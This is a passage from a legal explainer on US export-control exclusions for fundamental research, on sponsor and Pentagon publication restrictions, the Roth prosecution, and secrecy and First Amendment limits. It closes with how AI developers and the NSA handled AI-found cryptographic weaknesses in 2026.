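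A laboratory outside a university therefore needs to know which set of regulations covers its results before it assumes that openness keeps them outside export control. If it is unsure, it can ask the State Department for a formal determination.

### What the exclusion never covers

The exclusion applies to what researchers produce, not to controlled information that others give them to work with. A note to section 734.8 makes this explicit for technology or software subject to the EAR that someone releases to researchers for their work. After six commenters complained that a longer draft of the note arbitrarily narrowed the freedom NSDD-189 was meant to protect, BIS shortened it but kept the principle. However, information that the provider intends the researchers to make public can count as published from the moment they receive it.

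The exclusion does not cover physical objects, even those made in a fundamental research project, according to the University of Rochester's *U.S. Export Control laws*. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* gives similar advice about equipment, software and proprietary information that researchers receive or use. Letting a foreign student in the United States use a controlled instrument is not a deemed export under the EAR unless she learns controlled technology from it. But the University of California warns that access to equipment covered by the ITAR may need a licence even in fundamental research.

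The limits on helping weapons programmes apply to work as well as to information. The EAR mostly do not regulate services, but they require Americans to obtain a licence for contracts, services or employment connected with missiles and with chemical or biological weapons in various countries. An American microbiologist who has published all her methods would still need a licence to take a job applying them in a foreign biological weapons programme. The EAR also prohibit servicing an item if a violation involving that item has occurred or is about to occur.

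### Four cases under the EAR

**A company team that plans a paper.** In one of BIS's examples, a scientist who studies high-powered lasers in a corporation's research laboratory wants to compare results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. Her employer must review the work before she can publish. If the company can use the review to keep her results secret, the results are subject to the EAR and she may need a licence for the conversation. Once the company has cleared everything she intends to share, and if she intends to publish it, she can discuss it freely before the paper appears.

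Suppose a Chinese graduate student at an American university joins a study of engine coatings, and an industrial sponsor offers the group confidential process data. If the sponsor allows the university to publish the data, the EAR do not apply to the transfer. If the agreement prohibits publication, BIS expects the sponsor to classify the data, ask the nationality of anyone who will see it, and obtain any necessary licence before handing it over. The group's own findings may still qualify as fundamental research if the sponsor checks the paper only to remove its confidential data, so the student could be free to discuss all the findings but barred from seeing the sponsor's data.

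**Unpublished negative results.** A team tests twelve ways of making a controlled material stronger, and none of them works. If the team writes up the failures and every journal rejects the paper, the results still qualify for the exclusion because the team intended to publish them. The case is less clear if nobody writes up the results, since the team arguably no longer intends to publish. The better view is that the results remain excluded as long as nobody has decided to restrict them. Section 734.8 ties intention to the freedom to publish, and the University of South Florida tells its researchers that results of fundamental research are outside the EAR whether or not they are published. The team could remove the doubt by posting the data on a public website.

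**Publishing a paper takes only the paper's contents outside the EAR.** Researchers who describe a new material without explaining how to make it therefore cannot rely on section 734.7 for the method. Whether section 734.8 still covers the method depends on why they omitted it. If they ran out of space and would give it to anyone who asked, it remains part of the fundamental research. If they held it back as a trade secret or because they thought it dangerous, the method becomes subject to the EAR, while the rest of the work stays outside.

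## How accepting a publication restriction ends the exclusion

The exclusion depends on the researchers' freedom to publish, which they can give up by contract. Suppose a university group studies a controlled battery material and may publish whatever it finds. Its unpublished data are outside the EAR. In the second year, the group gives a sponsor a veto over its papers in return for more money. Once the veto takes effect, the group is no longer free to publish the results it covers, and any technology or software in those results becomes subject to the EAR, even if the sponsor never uses the veto.

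Whether the data are on the Commerce Control List matters only once the exclusion has ended. If they are not listed (EAR99), the group can keep emailing them to colleagues in most countries. Even listed data may not need a licence for every country.

The effect is less clear if the sponsor can veto publication of only one experiment out of ten. Section 734.8 protects results "to the extent" that the researchers are free to publish them, which suggests that the other nine stay outside the EAR. But the definition of fundamental research also rules out proprietary and security restrictions, and an official could argue that a single veto disqualifies the whole project. The first reading is better, because a note to the section applies the rule on withheld results only to the technology or software that someone has decided to withhold. A university can avoid the argument by putting the restricted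 experiment under a separate agreement.

### Reviews that leave the exclusion intact

Many sponsors want to review a paper before it goes to a journal, and a review is not in itself a restriction. The current text of section 734.8, BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, allows a sponsor to check that publication would not compromise patent rights, as long as the check causes only a temporary delay. The regulation does not specify how long a temporary delay can last. A 60-day pause to file a patent application is easy to defend, but a pause the sponsor can renew indefinitely is not. A sponsor may also check that the paper does not inadvertently reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied.

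Both exceptions apply only if the review is "solely" for the stated purpose. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, explained in guidance printed with the 2001 regulations that research is no longer fundamental if a corporate sponsor will use its review to consider whether to keep the new results as trade secrets. This applies even if the sponsor could not keep them secret without the researcher's cooperation. A right to comment can therefore end the exclusion, as a right to approve can, if the sponsor uses it to ask for secrecy. A sponsor who can only suggest changes has no power over what the researchers publish.

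Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can accept broader prepublication review without losing the exclusion. Their institution can review their papers under any "appropriate system" it has devised for controlling what they release, and the regulation does not limit that review to patents or borrowed data. Their results stay outside the EAR while the review is pending, even though the institution might refuse permission to publish. A university scientist loses the exclusion as soon as she agrees to give a sponsor the same power. If the federal institution does refuse, its decision to withhold the results brings them under the EAR, as anyone else's would.

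### Approval rights and government controls

A sponsor's right to approve publication ends the exclusion for the results it covers. For research that the US government funds, BIS gives three examples of security controls with this effect:

- a government review before publication, with a right to withhold permission;
- limits on showing unpublished information to people who are not US citizens, or to other categories of people;
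- limits on who may take part in the research, such as a ban on non-citizens.

A contract that merely mentions the export control laws does not contain such a control, so a university can sign a standard promise to obey the ITAR without losing the exclusion.

Results under government controls can still qualify once the researchers have satisfied all the controls and are free to publish. The older rules were less strict while a project was under way. In one of the 2001 examples, the Pentagon had 90 days to review each paper and had to approve any foreign nationals on the project. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, researchers who kept to those terms did not need to worry about violating the EAR, so they could presumably share data with a foreign scientist whom the Pentagon had approved. The present wording also requires that they be free to publish without restriction, which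 they are not while the Pentagon can still refuse permission. On a plain reading, the Pentagon's approval of the foreign scientist is no longer enough, and the university should check whether the data need a licence.

The bureau also treated private sharing differently from publication. A researcher who broke the contract's controls by sending results to one foreign colleague could violate the EAR and face criminal penalties. If she published them instead, she would break the contract and perhaps other laws, but not the EAR.

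Some researchers voluntarily show the government a draft, perhaps because a finding worries them. Their research counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. Its status is less certain while they wait for an answer. Researchers who have promised nothing are still free to publish, so they appear to keep the exclusion under the general rule, but those who have agreed not to publish until the agency replies have accepted a limit on publication.

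The exclusion returns when the restrictions end, for example because a sponsor's veto expires after two years or the sponsor clears a paper earlier. Under the regulation, results qualify "once" the restrictions have gone, so the change probably does not excuse earlier disclosures. A researcher who showed data to a foreign student in month 6 without a required licence would still have broken the rules after the veto expired in month 24.

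### Results that researchers decide to withhold

Researchers can lose the exclusion even if they have no sponsor. Under a note to section 734.8, technology or software in research results becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary.

The note applies whatever the reason for withholding, so it covers dangerous methods as well as trade secrets. This makes some sense. If a virologist leaves a method out of her paper because a terrorist could use it, the method can fall under controls meant to keep such knowledge from certain countries. But leaving it out also gives her legal duties she would have avoided by publishing everything, such as checking whether the method is on the control list before she discusses it with a foreign colleague.

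A decision to withhold results counts even if nobody writes it down. Once a laboratory agrees to keep a process to itself, it can no longer treat conversations about that process as open research, even the next day. A dated record is worth keeping, because without one the laboratory may struggle years later to show an investigator what it decided and when.

### The Pentagon's disclosure clause

Researchers who work under Pentagon contracts may accept a publication restriction without recognising it as one. The restriction is in clause 252.204-7000, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), of the Pentagon's contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause bars a contractor from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related programme, to anyone outside its own organisation. This includes Americans, so the ban is broader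 than export control. It does not apply if the information is already public, or if the contracting officer has, in writing, approved the release or determined that the project is fundamental research.

Without such a determination, researchers need approval for every paper that contains new information. They must request it at least ten business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's reply. Because this government review allows the officer to withhold permission, the results are subject to the EAR until the officer approves their release.

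Louisiana Tech (2019) cites the clause in a checklist of contract terms that may cause the university to lose the exclusion. The checklist also cites an Army Research Laboratory clause that requires researchers to "confer and consult" before releasing information. That clause's reference to "non-releasable" unclassified information implies that somebody can forbid a release, which goes beyond consultation. A university should find out who decides whether information can be released before it signs.

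The written determination exempts a whole project from the ban. To qualify, the project must have been defined and negotiated by the contracting office with the contractor and whoever will do the research. It must also involve no "covered defense information", a category that includes controlled unclassified information (CUI) connected with the contract. The 2013 version of the clause lacked the second condition.

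That version introduced the written determination. The accompanying rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013), said the contracting officer should prepare it before the researchers start work. One commenter wanted all funded research to count as fundamental unless the department decided otherwise. The department replied that this presumption might suit grants, but that contract research is often applied or advanced work that could lead to future defence technologies.

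This is a reasonable description of much contract research, but NSDD-189 makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research, and the clause restricts unclassified results by default. A project can fully meet the directive's definition and still be under the ban because no officer has written the determination. The DFARS does not cover grants, so a professor with a Pentagon grant may be free to publish experiments that a colleague working under a contract needs permission to report.

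When a university joins a project as a subcontractor, the main contractor must put a similar restriction into the subcontract, and the university must send its requests through the main contractor. A commenter objected that this contradicted the Department of Defense's 2010 memorandum on fundamental research, which said that restrictions on the main contractor should not pass down to the people doing such research. The department answered that a determination would also cover subcontractors for the part of the work it describes. But the department would not let subcontractors bypass the main contractor, because the government has no contract with them. A university subcontractor therefore depends partly on the main contractor's willingness to raise the matter.

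The Department of War kept the clause when it revised these rules in 2026. Under its *Class Deviation* (2026), issued in July, contracting officers insert the clause when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be sensitive and unsuitable for public release. In 2013 the department said an officer could leave the clause out after judging that the contractor may freely release the information. A university that expects to publish everything should first ask the officer to leave the clause out, and ask for a written determination if the officer refuses.

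### Promises outside the contract

A researcher can accept a restriction outside the research contract. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns staff about "side deals", such as a confidentiality agreement between the lead researcher and the sponsor that limits the release of findings but is not mentioned in the research contract. An email in which a professor promises to hold back a formula until the sponsor's product is on sale could have the same effect.

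Researchers can also accept a sponsor's terms on who joins the team. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* says that investigators can destroy the exclusion by treating foreign nationals on a project as a sponsor wants, and that both they and the university may face penalties.

A side promise is dangerous mainly because the university does not know about it. Its export control office reads the contract, finds no restriction and tells the laboratory that foreign students may take part. The students then work with unpublished data that are subject to the EAR, some of which may require a licence. Confidentiality terms that AI evaluators sign can cause the same problem if the people who approve the project never see them.

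A professor may have no authority to bind the university, so a court might not enforce her promise to withhold results. Unenforceability is a weak defence under the EAR, because section 734.8 refers to restrictions that researchers have accepted and does not require them to be enforceable. If she means to keep the promise, she has decided to withhold the results whether or not a court would enforce it.

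### A two-year grant with five clauses

Suppose an American university is offered a two-year grant to study materials for infrared detectors, some of which fall under the EAR and others under the ITAR. The draft agreement has five clauses that affect publication or staffing. The table gives the most likely ruling on each clause alone.

| Clause | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor has 30 days to comment on each paper | The exclusion survives if the authors may ignore the comments | It probably survives |
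| The sponsor may delay a paper by 60 days to file a patent | It survives | It probably survives, though no rule says so |
| The sponsor may remove its own confidential data | It survives for the university's results | It probably survives for the university's results |
| The sponsor must approve each paper | It ends until the sponsor approves | It ends |
| No foreign nationals may work on the project | It ends if the government is the sponsor, and probably if a company is | It ends if the government is the sponsor, and is doubtful if a company is |

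The ITAR rulings are less certain because the State Department has no list of permitted reviews. The rulings on the sponsor's reviews depend on the words "other restrictions on publication" in the text on CustomsMobile. A university can reasonably argue that a short pause is not a restriction, because the paper still comes out with every result, but this reading lacks the explicit support that the EAR give.

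The clause on confidential data needs to define "sponsor data" carefully. If the term means files the sponsor handed over, the university can remove them and publish its own findings. If it also includes results the university produces with the sponsor's money, the sponsor can keep those results secret, and the exclusion no longer applies to them. Louisiana Tech has its staff check whether an agreement lets the sponsor claim the resulting information as proprietary or a trade secret.

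The ban on foreign nationals is the hardest to judge when the sponsor is a company. It does not stop anyone from publishing, but the EAR's definition of fundamental research refers to restrictions that researchers accept for proprietary or national security reasons, without limiting these to restrictions on publication. A company that excludes foreign scientists to protect its secrets probably has a proprietary reason. The ITAR's wording gives the university a better argument, because it refers to restrictions on publication when the government does not fund the research. However, the definition reproduced by the University of Mississippi also distinguishes fundamental research from research whose results are restricted for proprietary reasons. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga treats any clause that forbids foreign participation as ending the exclusion, which is prudent because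 a mistake under the ITAR can lead to prosecution.

If the university signs all five clauses, the approval clause alone ends the exclusion, even though three of the others are harmless. The university should try to remove the ban on foreign nationals and replace the right of approval with a right to comment. Louisiana Tech recommends negotiating different language where possible, for instance by showing that the university's share of a larger project is fundamental research.

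If the sponsor refuses, the university can still accept the grant, but it would then have to classify the results, control who sees them and apply for licences where necessary. Keeping foreign nationals off the project would not be enough, because a team member who describes controlled results at a departmental seminar may release them to foreign students in the audience.

### United States v. Roth

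John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, was a part-owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company. In 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to influence airflow over an aircraft. In a second phase, the company would test the actuators in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft. That phase led to Roth's prosecution under the ITAR and the Arms Export Control Act.

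In *USA v. John Roth, et al*, the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court's opinion, Martin (2011) says that the second-phase contract and Roth's subcontract included rules barring foreign nationals from the project. The prosecutors, Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, wrote in *Government’s Trial Brief* that the clause on export-controlled data stood directly above Roth's signature. Roth had also written in his own plan for the project that export controls applied.

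Roth nevertheless assigned a Chinese doctoral student to the work, along with an American. At first the company tried to restrict the controlled data to the American. From about July 2005, according to Dedrick and colleagues, the company, with Roth's consent, had the American send his weekly reports to the Chinese student as well. An Iranian student also had access to a test stand built for the project. When Roth proposed in 2006 that the Iranian replace the Chinese student, the company objected. Roth then asked the university to seek an export licence, and its export control officer learned who had been doing the work.

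Roth told the officer that the research subject was in the public domain, but she concluded that the data were controlled and warned him to take nothing from the second phase on an upcoming trip to China. He went to China in May 2006 with a project report on paper, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop that held a related proposal to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Nobody opened the electronic files there, but under the ITAR, carrying technical data abroad is an export.

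While he was there, Roth had the Chinese student use a Chinese professor's email account to send him a draft conference paper that contained project data. Back in Tennessee, the dean of engineering told Roth that he needed the university's approval to present the student's results. According to Dedrick and colleagues, Roth never received it and sent the draft to the Iranian student anyway. A professor with an unrestricted grant could have argued that such a draft came from fundamental research. For Roth, an intention to publish was not enough, because his contract limited who could see the data and he was not free to publish them.

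In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of one count of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one count of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, Roth argued that the data were not defence articles because the planned tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The court rejected this, holding that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone, and upheld all the convictions in January 2011. It did not rule on whether the research was fundamental or on when a restriction ends the exclusion, so the case is not a precedent on either point.

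Roth would also have struggled to claim the exclusion for much of this work under any contract, because the ITAR limit it to research at accredited American institutions of higher learning, and the American student produced his reports at a company. The data were controlled because they concerned a military drone. If the same contract terms had applied to a study of an unlisted subject, Roth could have lost the contract for breaking them, but he would not have exported a defence article without a licence.

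The funding source is weaker evidence than the court's account might suggest. The Air Force paid with "6.2" funds, which the Department of War's *Class Deviation* on research contracting identifies as the budget for applied research. Martin treated Roth's knowledge of the 6.2 funding as a sign that Roth knew export controls applied. But applied research can be fundamental under both NSDD-189 and the ITAR, so a scientist with 6.2 money should check the restrictions in her contract before concluding that the exclusion is gone.

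For other researchers, the court's most important holding was that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Supreme Court declined to hear Roth's challenge to this reading. The trial judge had told the jury that negligence, a mistake or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful would not be enough to convict. A scientist who honestly misreads a publication clause therefore has a defence to the criminal charge. Roth, however, had signed the export control clause, and both his university and his company had warned him before he left for China.

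## Secrecy rules that reach open research, and the constitutional limit on them

Research that meets every condition of the exclusion can still become secret under other rules. The four most important are classification, the Atomic Energy Act's controls on nuclear weapons information, patent secrecy orders, and the rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI). Most of these rules bind people who work for the government, take its money or ask it for a patent. They restrict a privately funded scientist much less. If the government tries to stop her from publishing, it has to overcome the First Amendment.

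### Who can classify information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, gives the power to classify new information to the president, the vice president and designated agency heads, who can delegate it to subordinates. Before classifying information, an official must decide that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security. The order prohibits classifying basic research that has no clear connection with national security.

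The most important limit for private researchers is that an official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had somebody produce it or controls access to it. If a mathematician finds a flaw in a cipher at her own expense and describes it to an agency, the agency can use the order to classify its own analysis of the flaw but not her notebook.

Scientists can give up this protection. A company that does the same work under a government contract has produced the result for the government. Anyone who receives a security clearance must sign a nondisclosure agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise, by a former CIA officer, to let the agency read his writing before publication. Without a contract or a promise, an agency that wants to keep a private discovery secret has to persuade the discoverer or find a statute that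 covers it.

### Nuclear weapons information

Congress passed such a statute in 1946. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "Restricted Data" unless the government has removed them from that category. The category also covers data on producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and on using it to generate energy.

These data are secret from the moment they are created, without any official having to act. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) describe them as "born secret" and note that the rule covers private and university research as well as the government's own. A physicist without a clearance who works out a new trigger for a hydrogen bomb from textbooks has produced Restricted Data, perhaps without knowing it. Because the definition depends only on content,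 an accurate weapon design that an AI model wrote for a tester would probably qualify too.

The act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The penalty is lower for those who only have reason to believe that disclosure will have either effect. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Prosecutions are rare. According to Mark and Scher, security officials often prefer to handle leaks administratively, because a public trial can reveal or confirm more of the secret.

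The category has also shrunk because the Energy Department and its predecessors have declassified a good deal of it since 1946, partly to promote civilian nuclear power and to help verify arms-control treaties.

### Patent secrecy orders

Applying for a patent can put an inventor under a secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose her right to the patent, and a wilful breach can bring a fine and up to two years in prison. Inventors under an order can claim compensation for the damage it causes them.

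The power goes back to a 1917 statute, as Mark and Scher note, and it covers inventions that the government neither funded nor owns. But it depends on a patent application, so the office can't use it against a scientist who publishes her method and never seeks a patent. A scientist who wants both a patent and a paper takes a risk if she files first, because the office could issue a secrecy order before the paper comes out.

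### Controlled unclassified information

A 2010 executive order created the controlled unclassified information (CUI) label to replace various agency markings such as "for official use only". Information qualifies as CUI only if the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control that kind of information. An official therefore cannot make information CUI just by stamping it.

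A university usually takes on the duty to protect CUI through a contract, grant or data agreement. If an agency gives a laboratory a confidential map of weak points in the power grid, and the agreement says the map is CUI, the laboratory must protect it. Whether the laboratory must also protect its own findings depends on whether they reveal the map's contents and whether it produced them on the agency's behalf. If the laboratory had drawn its own map from public sources with its own money, the CUI rules would not apply to that map, even if the two were identical.

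An agency can conflict with NSDD-189 when it treats a researcher's unclassified results as CUI. The directive allows restrictions on unclassified, federally funded fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. Some kinds of CUI are based on a statute, but others are based only on a regulation or policy. If an agency uses a category without a statutory basis to hold back a professor's fundamental research results, it acts contrary to the directive.

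Officials can reply that properly conducted fundamental research never becomes controlled unclassified information (CUI). The label for export-controlled information, for example, should not apply to results that the exclusion keeps outside export control. That argument works if the agency asks whether the research is fundamental before marking the results. If the agency marks them first and the university accepts the marking, the university has agreed to a restriction, which may itself disqualify the research as fundamental.

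The Pentagon avoids the clash by refusing to call a contract project fundamental research if it involves CUI connected with the contract. That keeps the two policies formally consistent, but one controlled dataset can then subject the whole project to the ban on disclosure. Before signing, a university should therefore ask the agency to list exactly what it considers CUI.

### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

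An order that forbids someone to publish is a prior restraint, and US courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that the chief purpose of the guarantee of a free press is to prevent censorship before publication.

Forty years later, the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, 6 to 3. As Mark and Scher point out, classification alone did not stop the newspapers from printing the history. The government needed a court order to do that.

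In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin that planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from published material, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. The government argued that his article contained Restricted Data.

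In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren found that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, partly because those papers were a history and partly because a statute covered the information in the article. He barred publication while the case continued.

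The appeals court never ruled on whether he was right. In September 1979 another Wisconsin paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by an amateur researcher that set out much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

Warren's order was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make privately produced knowledge secret from the moment it is created. But *The Progressive* is still the best evidence that a judge may stop the publication of technical information if the possible harm is catastrophic and Congress has legislated on the subject. The order delayed the article by about six months but did not keep the idea secret.

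### Source code as speech

In the 1990s, two academics challenged the rules that required a licence to export encryption software. Both cases concerned source code, the form of a program that people can read.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed a licence under the ITAR. He argued that this left him unable to teach the algorithm, present it at conferences or publish it. In 1996 a district judge agreed that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The government then moved most commercial encryption to the EAR, and Bernstein challenged those rules too.

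In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the EAR gave officials too much discretion over what cryptographers could publish, with too few safeguards. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003. The panel's opinion therefore binds no court, although lawyers still quote it.

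The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on whether machine-readable object code is protected speech, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher read the panel as having denied that protection. They compare object code with an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training, and conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect the weights. The comparison may be a good one, but *Bernstein* does not settle whether the weights are protected.

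Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that such code is mainly functional and only incidentally expressive. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. Because the encryption rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

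*Junger* is binding law in the Sixth Circuit, but it leaves open how much protection source code receives. Later courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does, whether or not they considered it speech. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a judge upheld an engineer's indictment for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. A scientific paper has a stronger claim to protection than a program, because a person has to read and understand the paper before it has any effect.

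### How the NSA came to review cryptography papers

Cryptographers had argued with the government about secrecy for years before Bernstein sued. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was largely alone in the field in the United States. Then university researchers began to publish strong ciphers.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was sponsoring a symposium at Cornell that autumn. He warned that people who published or presented work on cryptography might be breaking the ITAR. The NSA said Meyer had written on his own initiative, but the inventors of the RSA cipher, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stopped mailing out copies of their paper for several months. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography,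 took legal advice and then presented two graduate students' papers at Cornell himself, because the students would have had more to lose from a prosecution.

The Justice Department's 1978 advice that the ITAR could not require approval for privately generated, unclassified information was a response to this dispute. The NSA had already tried another approach. In April 1978, at the agency's request, the patent office issued secrecy orders against two private inventions, a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and his partners. Davida's university protested, and the press took up both cases. The government lifted the order against Davida in June and the one against Nicolai in October.

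The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics would accept. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group, which recommended a voluntary system in February 1981. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Under this system, an author could send the NSA a manuscript before publication. If the agency thought the paper would harm national security, it would ask the author to change it or hold it back, and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the matter to an advisory committee, whose opinion bound neither side. The author could still publish if the agency or the committee objected.

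Some authors used the system during the 1980s, and the NSA objected to few of their papers. The system faded because the agency had no power over anyone who chose not to take part, and the field was growing quickly in companies and in other countries. Secrecy orders worked no better against researchers abroad. In January 1987 the patent office, acting for the Army, issued one against three scientists in Israel for an identification method they had already lectured on. The government soon withdrew the order.

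Two years later, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A reviewer passed on a copy, and the programmer John Gilmore posted it on the internet. Voluntary review could delay a paper only if the author cooperated and nobody else released a copy.

### The discoveries of 2026

By 2026, AI models were finding weaknesses in cryptography, and their developers had to decide what to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

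On 30 November Anthropic published further results on lattice cryptography, which is also meant to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the company had first shared the work with the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but reduced long-term confidence in one type of lattice.

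By contrast, Anthropic and another leading developer, OpenAI, decided not to publish the methods behind a further set of discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The researchers had been testing what unreleased models could do, so the withheld attacks are evaluation results.

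So far, the companies have published attacks that do not work against systems in use and withheld those that might. Security researchers commonly make the same distinction when they find a flaw in a product, and give the manufacturer time to fix it. The repair takes longer here because the flaw is in the mathematics, so every organisation that relies on the affected cryptography has to replace it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their systems until the first half of 2027.

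The NSA had also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on AI-powered cryptography, and they did, according to two unnamed sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. One of the sources said Anthropic's pause began in October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei agrees that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He likens the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

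According to Geo News, the NSA is considering stronger measures: a first look at significant findings in AI-assisted code-breaking, security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and limits on what commercial users can do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

The first look resembles the system of 1981. It might work better for a while, because a handful of companies now have the most capable models, whereas the NSA had to deal with scattered academics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when.

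The main objection is that other countries can make the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that there is no way to keep "a monopoly over math". One of the unnamed sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. This is a strong argument against a long pause, but it is weaker against keeping one working attack secret for a few months, because even a short delay gives banks and software companies time to replace vulnerable systems.

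### The legal status of the withheld attacks

Anthropic and OpenAI refer to "close consultation on what to disclose and when" but do not mention a classification decision or an order. As far as the public record shows, the withheld attacks are confidential company research that the companies chose not to publish after talking to the government.

If the companies found the attacks at their own expense, Executive Order 13526 does not let officials classify the companies' findings. The NSA can classify its own tests of the attacks and anything it tells the companies in return. If any of the work was done under a government contract, officials may be able to classify that part too. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it. That could easily happen to staff whose employer agreed to treat its findings as government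 information.

The other secrecy rules barely apply. The attacks are unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a patent secrecy order requires a patent application. The companies' own copies are CUI only if the companies produced or hold them for the government.

Export control is more relevant, because the exclusion does not cover results that a company has decided to withhold. The Commerce Control List covers systems designed to break encryption and the technology to develop them, so the methods may need a licence for some destinations. A licence exception for encryption lets American companies share a good deal with their own foreign employees, but sending the methods to a cryptographer at a foreign university would need more care. Publishing the methods in full would generally take them outside the EAR.

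Section 798 of the federal criminal code might go further. It makes it a crime to publish classified information about the government's codes and ciphers. Information is "classified" if an agency has specifically designated it for restricted distribution for reasons of national security, and the definition does not expressly require the government to own it. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the section covers a private discovery about a cipher that the government uses. Courts would have good reason to reject this reading, since it would let an agency stop any mathematician from publishing her own theorem by designating it for restricted distribution.

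The companies therefore probably remain free to publish, at least until the government obtains an injunction. They may still feel pressure not to, since they depend on the government for contracts and export permissions. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict Anthropic's models with a single letter. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade people but may not suppress speech by threatening official action. A company would have to sue to rely on that ruling, and a company that agrees with the request has no reason to sue.

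### Would a scheme for classifying AI research survive in court?

The NSA's proposals concern one field, but some people want the government to have the power to classify AI research more generally. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Mark and Scher think classification is sound policy, so their doubts about its legality carry extra weight.

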